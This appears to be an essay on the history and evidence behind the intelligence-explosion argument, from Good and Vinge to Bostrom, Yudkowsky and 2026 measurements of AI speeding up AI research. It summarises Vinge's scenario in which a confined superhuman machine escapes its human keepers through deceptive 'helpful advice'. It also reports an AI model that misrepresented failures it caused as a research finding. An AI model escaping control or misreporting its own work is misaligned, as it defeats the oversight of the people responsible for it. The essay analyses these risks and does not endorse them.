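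People who quote the passage often leave out the condition in step 6. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), for example, ends the quotation at the point where machines leave us far behind. The condition matters because Good expected people to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself. This is close to circular, because people could rely on its advice about control only if it were already honest and willing to help. They might be able to check advice they could not have thought of themselves, as a student can follow a proof they could not have discovered. But they would need to understand the advice well enough to notice a flaw that the machine had reason to hide.

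Good also considered a machine that refuses to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job, an idea he took from a science fiction story. He replied that such a machine could improve itself gradually, by acquiring new equipment, until it had changed "out of all recognition". This reply preserves the argument for an explosion, but it makes the condition that the machine be docile harder to meet, because a machine that started out docile might not remain so after rebuilding itself.

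Good's paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much. He added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine could instead cause an equally enormous loss. His estimate is therefore as much a reason to delay building the machine as to hurry.

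### Bowden's objection

In August 1962 B. V. Bowden, a British computing pioneer, said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the cost. He took Bowden's remark as a sign that highly intelligent people can overlook the possibility of an intelligence explosion.

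Good gave no evidence in 1965 for the figure of double, but he had said more three years earlier in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). He argued there that the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine equal to a human baby would cost many times more, but one equal to the baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could educate that machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He also suggested that human intelligence might have stopped where it did for reasons that wouldn't apply to machines, such as the risk of a bigger head making us top-heavy.

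Experience with modern AI does not support a jump to ultraintelligence at twice the price. Genewein and colleagues describe how performance tends to rise with computing power along a smooth curve, with each further gain costing more. Bowden is still wrong, because human brains do not get cheaper to produce, while the computing cost of running a given AI system falls by a factor of at least four a year on Genewein and colleagues' conservative estimate. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. At those prices, a machine no cleverer than a person would soon be worth building, and if it could do AI research, its owners could put very many copies to work on a better one.

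### The growth equation

Whether self-improvement leads to an explosion depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. A simple equation makes this precise. Let I be a system's capability, and suppose that the system does the research that raises it:

dI/dt = k·I^r

The left side is the speed at which capability rises. The constant k sets the initial speed, and the exponent r sets how strongly that speed depends on capability. Doubling capability doubles the speed if r is 1, quadruples it if r is 2, and multiplies it by about 1.4 if r is 0.5.

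Suppose that capability starts at 1 and that k is 0.1 per year, so that capability at first rises by 10% a year. For any r other than 1, the solution is

I(t) = [1 + (1 − r)·k·t]^(1/(1 − r))

With r = 0.5, capability after ten years is (1 + 0.5)², or 2.25. With r = 1, growth is exponential, and capability after ten years is e, about 2.72. With r = 2, capability after t years is 1/(1 − 0.1t), which grows without limit as t approaches ten.

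| r | Type of growth | After 5 years | After 9 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Slower than exponential | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.25 |
| 1 | Exponential | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.72 |
| 2 | Infinite in finite time | 2 | 10 | No finite value |

Genewein and colleagues credit the mathematician Ray Solomonoff with first discussing the finite-time case for AI, in 1985. He called the moment of divergence the "infinity point". For example, suppose a community of machine researchers takes four years to double its own speed. Working twice as fast, it then doubles its speed again in two years, then in one year, and so on. The intervals never add up to more than eight years, however many doublings there are.

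Nothing physical becomes infinite, so the equation must fail before that point. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend the curve into an S, with rapid growth and then a plateau. An explosion in Good's sense does not require infinity, because the plateau could lie far above the human level. In 1962 he defined "explosive" as far faster than any science had developed before.

Early measurements may not show which kind of growth is under way. After ten years, capability is 2.59 with r = 0.9 and 2.87 with r = 1.1, a difference that any real measurement of AI progress could easily miss. After 99 years, capability is about 970 in the first case and 10^20 in the second, where it becomes infinite a year later.

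There is also no natural unit for I. On an index that rises by one point whenever capability doubles, exponential growth is a straight line. Steady progress on a benchmark therefore doesn't rule out feedback. Growth to infinity in finite time would still show up on such an index, because the index would go to infinity at the same moment.

### Chalmers's reconstruction

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers restated Good's argument in a form that makes its assumptions easier to examine. He wrote "AI" for a machine of at least human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. His argument has three premises:

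1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++ before too long. He qualifies each statement with "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters, a lack of interest in building such machines and deliberate efforts to prevent them. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" within decades, so he claimed far less about dates than Good did.

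Chalmers supported the second premise with the idea of an extendible method, one that people can improve to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve it to produce geniuses. Programming and machine learning seem extendible. This is a better answer to Bowden than Good's guess about cost, because it identifies what reproduction lacks.

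The third premise depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation of machines designs a successor 10% more capable, the fiftieth successor is about 117 times as capable as the first machine. But if the gains shrink by half each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the machines keep improving without an explosion, because the total gain never passes about 21%.

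Chalmers's argument requires only that some ability helps to increase itself, as skill at AI research might, and that other important abilities rise along with it. Intelligence need not be a single quantity. The second condition is open to doubt, given how uneven the abilities of 2026 models are. A system could become very good at writing training code without getting much better at negotiation or biology.

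### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

The philosopher David Thorstad criticized the argument in a 2024 paper. He considers sustained, accelerating growth an extraordinary assumption that needs strong evidence, and gives several reasons to expect the opposite.

One objection to Good's argument is that good ideas become harder to find, since researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. Computer chips are the standard example. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but economists estimate that each doubling took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Progress looked steady only because the industry kept adding people. If AI research behaves similarly, the remaining problems may be more than twice as hard by the time machines are twice as good at solving them.

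The usual reply is that chips did not design themselves. When AI does the research, progress also enlarges the research force, which may or may not grow fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor counts doubled about 21 times while research effort rose 18-fold, or slightly more than four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of transistor count. If denser chips could have done the research in proportion to their density, anything above one doubling would have been enough for r to exceed 1. So the best-known case of diminishing returns is compatible with an explosion. This rough calculation doesn't show that AI research has similarly high returns, and it ignores the better equipment that also helped chip researchers.

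Thorstad's other main objection is that research consists of many tasks, and the slowest can hold up the rest. If AI makes 80% of the work ten times as fast and leaves the other 20% unchanged, the whole project takes 28% of its former time, a speed-up of about 3.6 times. Even if the 80% took no time at all, the project would be only five times as fast. In AI research, the part that stays slow might be waiting for large experiments to finish or for a factory to deliver chips.

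A defender of Good can answer that researchers would turn to the slow tasks next, or would choose work that needs fewer experiments. Both are plausible for software but less so for building factories. Much depends on whether each bottleneck takes months or decades to overcome, which neither side can settle from first principles.

Good knew of both kinds of difficulty. In his 1962 chapter, he wondered whether a brain with too many neurons might have insurmountable organisational problems, as companies and countries can when they grow too large. He accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it "odds on" that there was none. In a note after the chapter, the editor raised an objection much like Thorstad's, that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them.

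Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only roughly linear gains, as in chess ratings. This partly reflects the units used, because a fixed difference in chess rating corresponds to a fixed ratio of the odds of winning. Still, it is a fair reason not to treat growth in hardware as growth in intelligence.

### What AI does for AI research in 2026

Good pictured the explosion as starting with a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task. But AI can begin to speed up its own improvement much earlier, since a system that does only part of the research may still make the research faster overall. Genewein and colleagues distinguish three ways for AI to improve AI: it can write better code and designs, produce material from which later systems learn, and divide work among many copies of itself. They say the automation of AI research has only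 just begun.

*Research acceleration* (2026), published in November by the AI company OpenAI, estimates that the company's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) completed without help 46% of the research tasks that staff gave them and that would take a person two to four hours. In March the figure was 23%. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that top researchers run up agent bills of $23,000 a day.

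A doubling in seven months is quick, but 46% of these tasks is less than 46% of research, because researchers choose which tasks to give an agent and presumably choose ones it has some chance of finishing. The weak results in writing complex code are also what we would expect if the bottleneck objection is right.

The research group Epoch AI held models to a higher standard by testing them on work from its own office. Staff graded the output by the criteria they apply to one another. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models of October met 65% of these criteria, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models under test so little text that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models. A research loop that ran without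 people could build on an error like that for a long time.

Newer models did better, but in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found in November that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the important results. Epoch had already dropped the task of making basic charts from the October test because a model could usually do it acceptably on the first try.

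Salvaggio describes an experiment with a similar outcome. Researchers took questions from their colleagues' unpublished submissions to the NeurIPS conference, gave them to agents, and asked the human authors to grade the results. The agents could set up experiments, but they were bad at choosing hypotheses and did not recognise when an approach had failed and they should start again. Salvaggio suspects that training on problems with checkable answers has made models strong at the part of research that is easiest to check.

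None of these tests measures whether research as a whole has become faster. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining data at Anthropic to try to find out. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

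Even if the doubling is real, it has two possible explanations. If r is above 1, the pace will keep rising as the models improve. But AI tools may instead have raised k, the general pace of research, just once, as better laboratory equipment would, and progress will settle at the new speed. One year of data is not enough to tell which explanation is right, though Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

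Commentators have drawn opposite conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such extrapolations with data on real work. He calculates that benchmarks imply AI can finish, with 80% success, tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI observes internally and 41 times as long as Google observes. His comparison is a strong reason to distrust dates based on benchmarks alone. It gives less reason to doubt that AI is improving, because OpenAI's own figures for real tasks are also rising.

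Genewein and colleagues discuss several obstacles that could slow the loop. High-quality human text may run out later this decade, and training on a model's own output can make today's systems worse, although human-level systems might produce better training material. Spending, energy and other resources would have to keep growing by many orders of magnitude. A large group of identical copies may also lack the variety that helps human teams achieve more than their members could separately.

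They estimate that the effective computing power available for AI grows by a factor of about 11 a year, with better hardware contributing a factor of about 1.5, rising investment 2.5 and better algorithms 3. If automated research doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the factor for algorithms would rise from 3 to 9 and the total to about 34. If investment then stopped growing, the total would fall to about 13.5, and most of the gain from automated research would be lost.

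### The forecast and the reversal

Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. In 1962 he had guessed that this would happen in 1978. As of 2026, no system has met his definition.

He was much better at predicting what kind of machine to expect. He wrote that it would probably contain a very large artificial neural network, work on a vast number of things in parallel, learn partly through reward and correction, and handle ordinary language well. The leading AI models of 2026 fit this description, except that they don't use the tiny radio transmitters he thought might link the artificial neurons. Until such a machine was built, he expected people and machines working closely together to produce the best intellectual work, and he thought that successes of this kind by about 1980 would attract large grants.

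The failed forecast suggests that Good underestimated how hard the first machine would be to build, but it has little bearing on his claim that such a machine, once built, would lead to better ones. Still, readers in 2000 had reason to discount the whole argument, because Good had been confident about a date and wrong.

Good later came to doubt his paper's opening sentence about the survival of man. When the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award in 1998, he wrote a short biography of himself in the third person, which nobody read aloud at the ceremony. In it he recalled the sentence and wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". After Good's death, his assistant Leslie Pendleton gave a copy to Barrat, who published the relevant lines.

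In 1962, Good hoped for a single machine under United Nations control, and imagined an American and a Russian machine meeting at a summit and deciding to join together. By 1998, he believed that international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared humanity to lemmings.

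## Vinge and Bostrom, 1993–1998: forecasts from computing power

Good had only guessed when the first ultraintelligent machine would arrive. In the 1990s several writers tried to calculate a date. They estimated how much computing a human brain does, then extended the trend in computer speed to find when machines would match it. The best known were Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction; Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University; and Nick Bostrom.

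### Vinge's singularity

Vinge presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) at a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor. He wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He listed four routes:

- Developers build a computer that is "awake" and more intelligent than people.
- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman intelligence.
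- People and computers work together so closely that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect.

Vinge thought that networks and better interfaces might be an easier path than pure AI, because people could build on a working intelligence without first having to understand it. Since then, AI has advanced much further than direct links between brains and computers.

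The first three routes depend largely on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. To avoid a deadline that kept moving, Vinge said he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge called it "the Singularity". In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops being well defined, as 1/x does at zero. The mathematician John von Neumann had used the word in the 1950s for a point in history beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. Vinge thought von Neumann was referring to ordinary technical progress, whereas Vinge meant the arrival of minds greater than ours.

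Vinge argued from evolution that prediction would fail beyond this point. Animals often adapt only as fast as natural selection allows. People can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying out possibilities in their heads. Minds that could do this much faster still would be as far ahead of us as we are of animals. Developments that we might expect in a million years could then happen within a century. Vinge wrote that science fiction writers had already noticed the difficulty, because their most careful extrapolations now ended in something they could not describe.

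This is a good reason to distrust detailed forecasts, but it doesn't rule out every forecast. A beginner playing a strong chess program can't predict its moves but can safely predict that it will win. Vinge made forecasts of this kind himself, including that people could not keep a superhuman machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner could do a year's worth of thinking in about 32 seconds of the masters' time, which would leave plenty of time to devise "helpful advice" that would also lead to freedom. The masters could refuse to act on advice they didn't understand, but they would then lose much of the benefit of having the machine.

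Vinge called a human-like mind that merely runs fast "weak superhumanity". He doubted that a dog's mind, however fast, would reach a human insight in a thousand years of thinking, and he expected "strongly superhuman" minds to differ from ours much as ours differ from dogs'. Bostrom later drew much the same distinction between speed and quality superintelligence.

Vinge was less certain than his opening lines suggest. At a 1992 workshop he described, most participants thought computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's raw power. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, in which case the computers of the day could be ten billion times too weak to match the brain. If the minority was right, Vinge wrote, hardware progress might level off in the early 2000s and the Singularity might never come. His own list of talks, *Miscellaneous nonfiction,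 and a bibliography*, includes a 2007 talk on that possibility, "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

### How much computing does a brain do?

Vinge largely assumed the hardware trend. Bostrom set out the calculation in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, which he wrote in 1997 and published in 1998. He used two estimates of the brain's processing power in operations per second.

One estimate comes from counting the brain's parts:

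10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10^17

Bostrom rounded this to 10^17. He thought the true figure could not be much higher but might be much lower, since large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise.

The other estimate is Moravec's. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Researchers understand it fairly well, and robot vision programs do a similar job. The calculation has four steps:

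1. The retina sends signals along about a million nerve fibres, each reporting an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image.
2. It does this about ten times a second, which makes ten million detections a second.
3. A vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions a second.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes about 10^14.

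The last step, scaling up from the retina to the whole brain, is the weakest. Moravec scaled by volume, although Bostrom described the method as scaling by the number of neurons. By Moravec's own figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, or 1,000 times as many. Scaling by neurons would give only 10^12 operations per second, which the fastest supercomputer of 1997 had already passed. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he once used neuron counts and arrived at 10^13. Scaling up from the retina also makes the large assumption that the rest of the brain does the same sort of work.

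Moravec found support in chess for his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of 3 × 10^12 instructions a second when playing, about a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a thousandth would have sounded just as plausible.

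When computers double in speed every 18 months, even large errors in the estimate move the date only moderately. An error of a factor of 100 shifts it by fewer than seven doublings, or less than ten years. The full range of estimates spanned more than a factor of 100. Bostrom reported in 2005 that simulating a whole brain at the level of detail planned for the Blue Brain project in Switzerland would take about 2 × 10^19 operations a second.

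### The hardware forecast and the machines that followed

Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, originally described the number of components on a chip. Bostrom applied it to processor speed, which he said doubled every 18 months and had recently doubled in as little as 12.

In round numbers, going from 10^12 operations a second in 1998 to 10^17 is a 100,000-fold increase, or about 17 doublings (2^17 is 131,072). At 18 months per doubling, that takes about 25 years, until 2023. Bostrom started from the fastest machine of December 1997, which did 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second. His dates for the higher estimate, 2015 and 2024, fit the unrounded figure of 2.5 × 10^17.

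| Estimate for the brain | Forecast, doubling every 12 months | Forecast, doubling every 18 months | First supercomputer to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 2004 | 2008 | Blue Gene/L, 2005 |
| 10^17 | 2015 | 2024 | Summit, 2018 |

Both machines arrived within the forecast range. In June 2026, the fastest system in the TOP500 (2026) ranking was LineShine, in Shenzhen, China, at 2.198 × 10^18 operations a second, about 22 times Bostrom's rounded upper estimate. Over the 28 and a half years since December 1997, the record speed doubled about every 17 months on average. Bostrom was willing to rely on Moore's law for only about fifteen years, and the trend lasted much longer.

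The record speed overstates the progress in chips, because buyers also paid for bigger machines. LineShine has nearly 14 million processor cores, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Bostrom noticed the problem in 2000 and suggested tracking how much computing a fixed sum buys. Moravec had done this from the start, since he thought nobody would devote a supercomputer worth tens of millions of dollars to imitating one person. He expected machines with 10^14 instructions a second to become cheap in the 2020s. His forecast was close, because a graphics card costing about $2,000 in the mid-2020s could do roughly that many simple arithmetic operations a second.

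Bostrom also expected AI researchers to wait up to ten years longer than the owners of the best supercomputers for comparable computing power. By 2026, the supercomputer owners no longer came first. The November supercomputer ranking had only 27 new systems, the fewest in its history. In *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, Shilov (2026) links this to AI data centres taking up the new hardware.

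### Where the software was to come from

Bostrom knew that a fast computer needs a suitable program. He had little hope for systems such as CYC, a huge store of facts and rules that a team had been typing in for over a decade. He proposed copying the brain's basic principles instead. This would require its learning rules, a suitable starting structure and plenty of sensory input, which cameras and microphones could supply.

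Bostrom worried most about the brain's starting structure. If every mental ability depended on its own complicated inborn circuit, engineers would have to discover and copy thousands of them. He cited evidence that the brain doesn't work this way. When experimenters rerouted the visual nerves of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, that part became sensitive to visual features. In people who lost their sight early in life, the visual cortex can take part in reading Braille by touch. The cortex also looks very similar across regions and species. This evidence suggests that the cortex is a general learning system shaped by experience, so engineers might have fairly little to copy.

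Bostrom made "a wild guess" that neuroscientists would know enough about the brain in about fifteen years, by 2012. Since he expected the hardware to arrive between 2004 and 2024, he concluded that there was a case for expecting superhuman AI in the first third of the twenty-first century. He expected the step from human level to superintelligence to be short, for reasons much like Good's. Faster chips would also speed up an existing AI, even if nobody improved its software.

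Moravec reported that many long-time AI researchers scoffed at this forecast, given how little the field had achieved in its first decades, and suggested a few centuries instead. He answered that computers in general had become 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers had worked with about a million instructions a second throughout. Their budgets had shrunk as fast as computing became cheaper, so they went from buying machines costing millions of dollars in the 1960s to ones costing about $10,000 in the late 1980s. By Moravec's estimate, they were trying to produce human intelligence with the computing power of an insect.

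Bostrom adopted this explanation and argued that the cause of past failure would soon disappear. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats thirty years of slow progress as proof that AI is impossible, but weak hardware may not have been the only cause. Moravec's best example was chess, where computer companies had kept lending researchers their fastest machines and programs had improved steadily. But chess programmers already had a method that benefits from speed, searching through possible moves, and nobody had a comparable method for understanding a story.

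### Does hardware supply the method?

The main objection to the forecasts was that researchers could have enough computing power and still not know how to build an AI. The mathematician Claude Shannon, one of the founders of the AI field, had made this point in 1963. He wrote that even with ten billion circuit elements, researchers would have no idea how to wire them into a working imitation of a brain (quoted in Muehlhauser's 2016 study of early AI forecasts). Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) make a related point about Moore's law in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. A forecaster can use Moore's law to predict when computers will reach a certain speed, but the claim that this speed is enough for AI still rests on the forecaster's judgement.

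The objection soon gained some support. When the computer Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, the lower of the two estimates, in 2005, Bostrom added a postscript noting that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred.

One partial explanation, which doesn't involve a missing method, is that the estimates cover the speed needed to run a mind but not to train it. A computer as fast as a brain would need twenty years to get through twenty years of experience. To finish in three months, a laboratory would need a machine 80 times as fast, which would take another nine or ten years to become available if speeds doubled every 18 months. Researchers also need many attempts. Vinge had allowed for this when he predicted that false starts would delay intelligent machines until hardware was well beyond the brain's power.

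The method that worked was deep learning, which trains artificial neural networks with many layers. In 2012, the year Bostrom had guessed, a network called AlexNet won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Developers have since used the same general approach to build the leading language models. Bostrom was right that the solution would be a network that learns from examples and needs enormous computing power.

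Bostrom was wrong about which learning rule would work. Developers train these networks by backpropagation, which traces the error in a network's output back through the network to find how much each connection contributed, and then adjusts the connections. Bostrom knew the technique but thought it "doesn't scale well" beyond a few thousand neurons, so he looked to neuroscience for a replacement. Engineers were able to make great progress with backpropagation, and used it to train AlexNet, which had about 650,000 neurons.

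Deep learning is therefore an answer to much of the objection. Once developers had a method that improved with scale, more computing brought better results over many orders of magnitude. Genewein and colleagues describe these "scaling laws" as highly predictive over a limited range. But the laws describe particular methods and sometimes break down, and no one in 1998 could have learned from them that such a method existed. It is also uncertain whether fixing the weaknesses of today's models will take new ideas or just more computing.

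### Three sources of growth

Bostrom and Moravec extrapolated hardware, but hardware has contributed the smallest part of recent growth. Compounding the yearly factors that Genewein and colleagues estimate for effective computing power gives these doubling times and ten-year totals:

| Source of growth | Factor per year | Doubling time | Factor over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better hardware for the same money | 1.5 | 21 months | 58 |
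| More spending on hardware | 2.5 | 9 months | 9,500 |
| More efficient algorithms | 3 | 8 months | 59,000 |
| All three together | 11.25 | 3.4 months | 32 billion |

The hardware factor has grown at a steady rate for about six decades, slightly slower than Bostrom's 18-month doubling, and accounts for only about a sixth of the total doublings. Someone in 1998 who predicted the future of chips perfectly but assumed constant budgets and algorithms would have badly underestimated the resources behind the AI of the 2020s.

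The rate of algorithmic progress also bears on the objection about method. Researchers estimate it by measuring the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance, such as AlexNet's 2012 score. That amount has fallen by a factor of about three each year, mostly through many small improvements and partly through breakthroughs. A newer estimate for modern models is a factor of six. So progress in software can be fairly steady too, at least once somebody has found an approach that works. But these estimates cover only results that AI has already achieved, so they cannot show how far away an unachieved one is.

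Of the three factors, growth in spending is the least certain to continue. If spending stayed constant and the other two factors kept growing at the same rates, the total would still grow 4.5-fold a year.

### The record of earlier forecasts

Vinge and Bostrom wrote after a long history of failed predictions, including two by founders of the field that were wrong by decades. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". In 1967 Marvin Minsky expected that within a generation researchers would have "substantially solved" the problem of creating artificial intelligence.

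Muehlhauser, who checked the original sources, found that later writers have often exaggerated this optimism. Simon went on to say that people would keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with customers face to face. The most extreme forecast, that a machine would have average human intelligence in "three to eight years", comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine that attributes it to Minsky. He vehemently denied having said it, and the article is unreliable: it also calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Researchers in general were more cautious than the famous ones. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 42% thought adult human-level AI was more than fifty years away.

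Armstrong and colleagues examined a collection of 95 dated forecasts of human-level AI made from 1950 to 2012. Among forecasts of dates up to 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts, so expertise made no visible difference. More than a third of all the forecasts put human-level AI between 15 and 25 years after the time of writing, and the forecasts that had already failed showed the same pattern. The middle of Vinge's window was about 25 years away when he wrote, which should make us suspicious of it. But Muehlhauser warns against reading too much into the pattern, because most of the forecasts in a version of this collection came from three groups, one of them a circle of futurists who knew each other.

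Case studies in the same paper make expertise look even less reliable. In the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the AI field its name, Minsky, Shannon and two others suggested that ten people could make a significant advance on problems such as language and abstraction in one summer. Their credentials were as good as anyone's. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, attacked the field in 1965 and correctly predicted that its early successes would give way to unexpected difficulties, partly because human language is so ambiguous. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a reasonable observer at the time would have trusted the wrong side. But Dreyfus also suggested that digital computers might be near their limit, which proved as wrong as Simon's forecast.

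Forecasts based on explicit trends did somewhat better. In 1999 Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who extrapolated computing power much as Moravec did, published predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split them into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them. The volunteers rated 42% as true or weakly true, which the researchers considered impressive for such specific claims. In his own reviews, Kurzweil had judged 102 of 108 predictions correct.

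Armstrong and colleagues explain part of this record by distinguishing "grind" from "insight". Grind is work that yields to effort and money, such as making chips smaller, and people can often predict it quite well. Insight requires a new idea, and nobody knows when one will come. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that on 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof he had found with the AI model Claude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035. If building AI depends on insight, dates are very uncertain in both directions, and the early optimists' mistakes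 are no reason to expect every forecast to be too early.

### What a missed date refutes

If a predicted event doesn't happen by its date, at least one of the assumptions behind the forecast was false. Simon and his colleagues assumed that the principles behind good chess would carry over to the rest of human thought. They didn't, and Deep Blue could only play chess. Bostrom's forecast is easier to learn from because he stated its parts separately. His hardware dates were good, his guess of 2012 was about right for the start of rapid progress, and his expectation that neuroscience would provide the learning rule was wrong.

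A missed date should also reduce trust in the method that produced it, often by a lot. Suppose we think a forecaster's method is equally likely to be sound or worthless. If it is sound, the machine has a 90% chance of arriving by the stated year, and if it is worthless, a 10% chance. If the year passes without the machine, the probability that the method is sound falls from 50% to 10%. After the 1960s, people were right to become much more sceptical of confident dates from AI's founders.

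But a failed forecast, like Good's, has almost no bearing on arguments that didn't use its method. Someone who concluded in 1990 that superintelligence was impossible because the early forecasts had failed was claiming much more than the evidence supported.

In 2008, Bostrom explained that he had deliberately written of "the case for" superhuman AI by 2033, without denying that there was a case against it. All things considered, he put the probability below 50%, which he thought was high enough to take the possibility seriously. That estimate would not be refuted if 2033 passed without a superintelligence. Vinge took a greater risk of being wrong by saying that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived after 2030.

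## Yudkowsky and Hanson, 2000–2010: how fast and how concentrated the change would be

Vinge and Bostrom had mostly asked when machines would overtake people. In the 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued about how fast the change would be and how concentrated. Researchers call the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence a takeoff. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project might make this transition in weeks or even hours and end up far ahead of everyone else. Hanson expected many competitors to share the gains, as happened when farming and industry spread.

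Their disagreement matters for safety. If one system could get far ahead before anyone reacted, its designers would have to get its goals right on the first attempt. People would have more chances to notice and correct mistakes if many comparable systems developed side by side.

### From hastening superintelligence to fearing it

In 1997, as a teenager, Yudkowsky argued that people should build a superintelligence as fast as possible. He reconstructs his reasoning in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, one of several essays he wrote in 2008 about his own mistakes. He had reasoned that if life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero and no choice is better than another. Even if there is a 90% chance of this, only the other 10% can make one plan better than another, so we should act as if life has a meaning. He concluded that we need a superintelligence to find that meaning for us, because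 philosophers have failed to find it in 2,500 years.

Yudkowsky used similar logic to dismiss the fear that a superintelligence would exterminate humanity. He argued that if extermination was the right thing to do, nobody should object, and if nothing was right or wrong, there was no reason not to build the machine. He later noticed that this argument depended on an unstated assumption that a superintelligence would do what was right once it had worked out what that was. A machine could know what people mean by "right" and have no motive to act on it.

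In 2000 Yudkowsky and the internet entrepreneur Brian Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They hoped to create an AI that could improve its own design. By 2001 he had begun to treat the machine's goals as something its designers would have to work on. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described the features that would make an AI benevolent. But he still saw this work as a precaution, and wasn't sure that a superintelligence could pursue a pointless goal.

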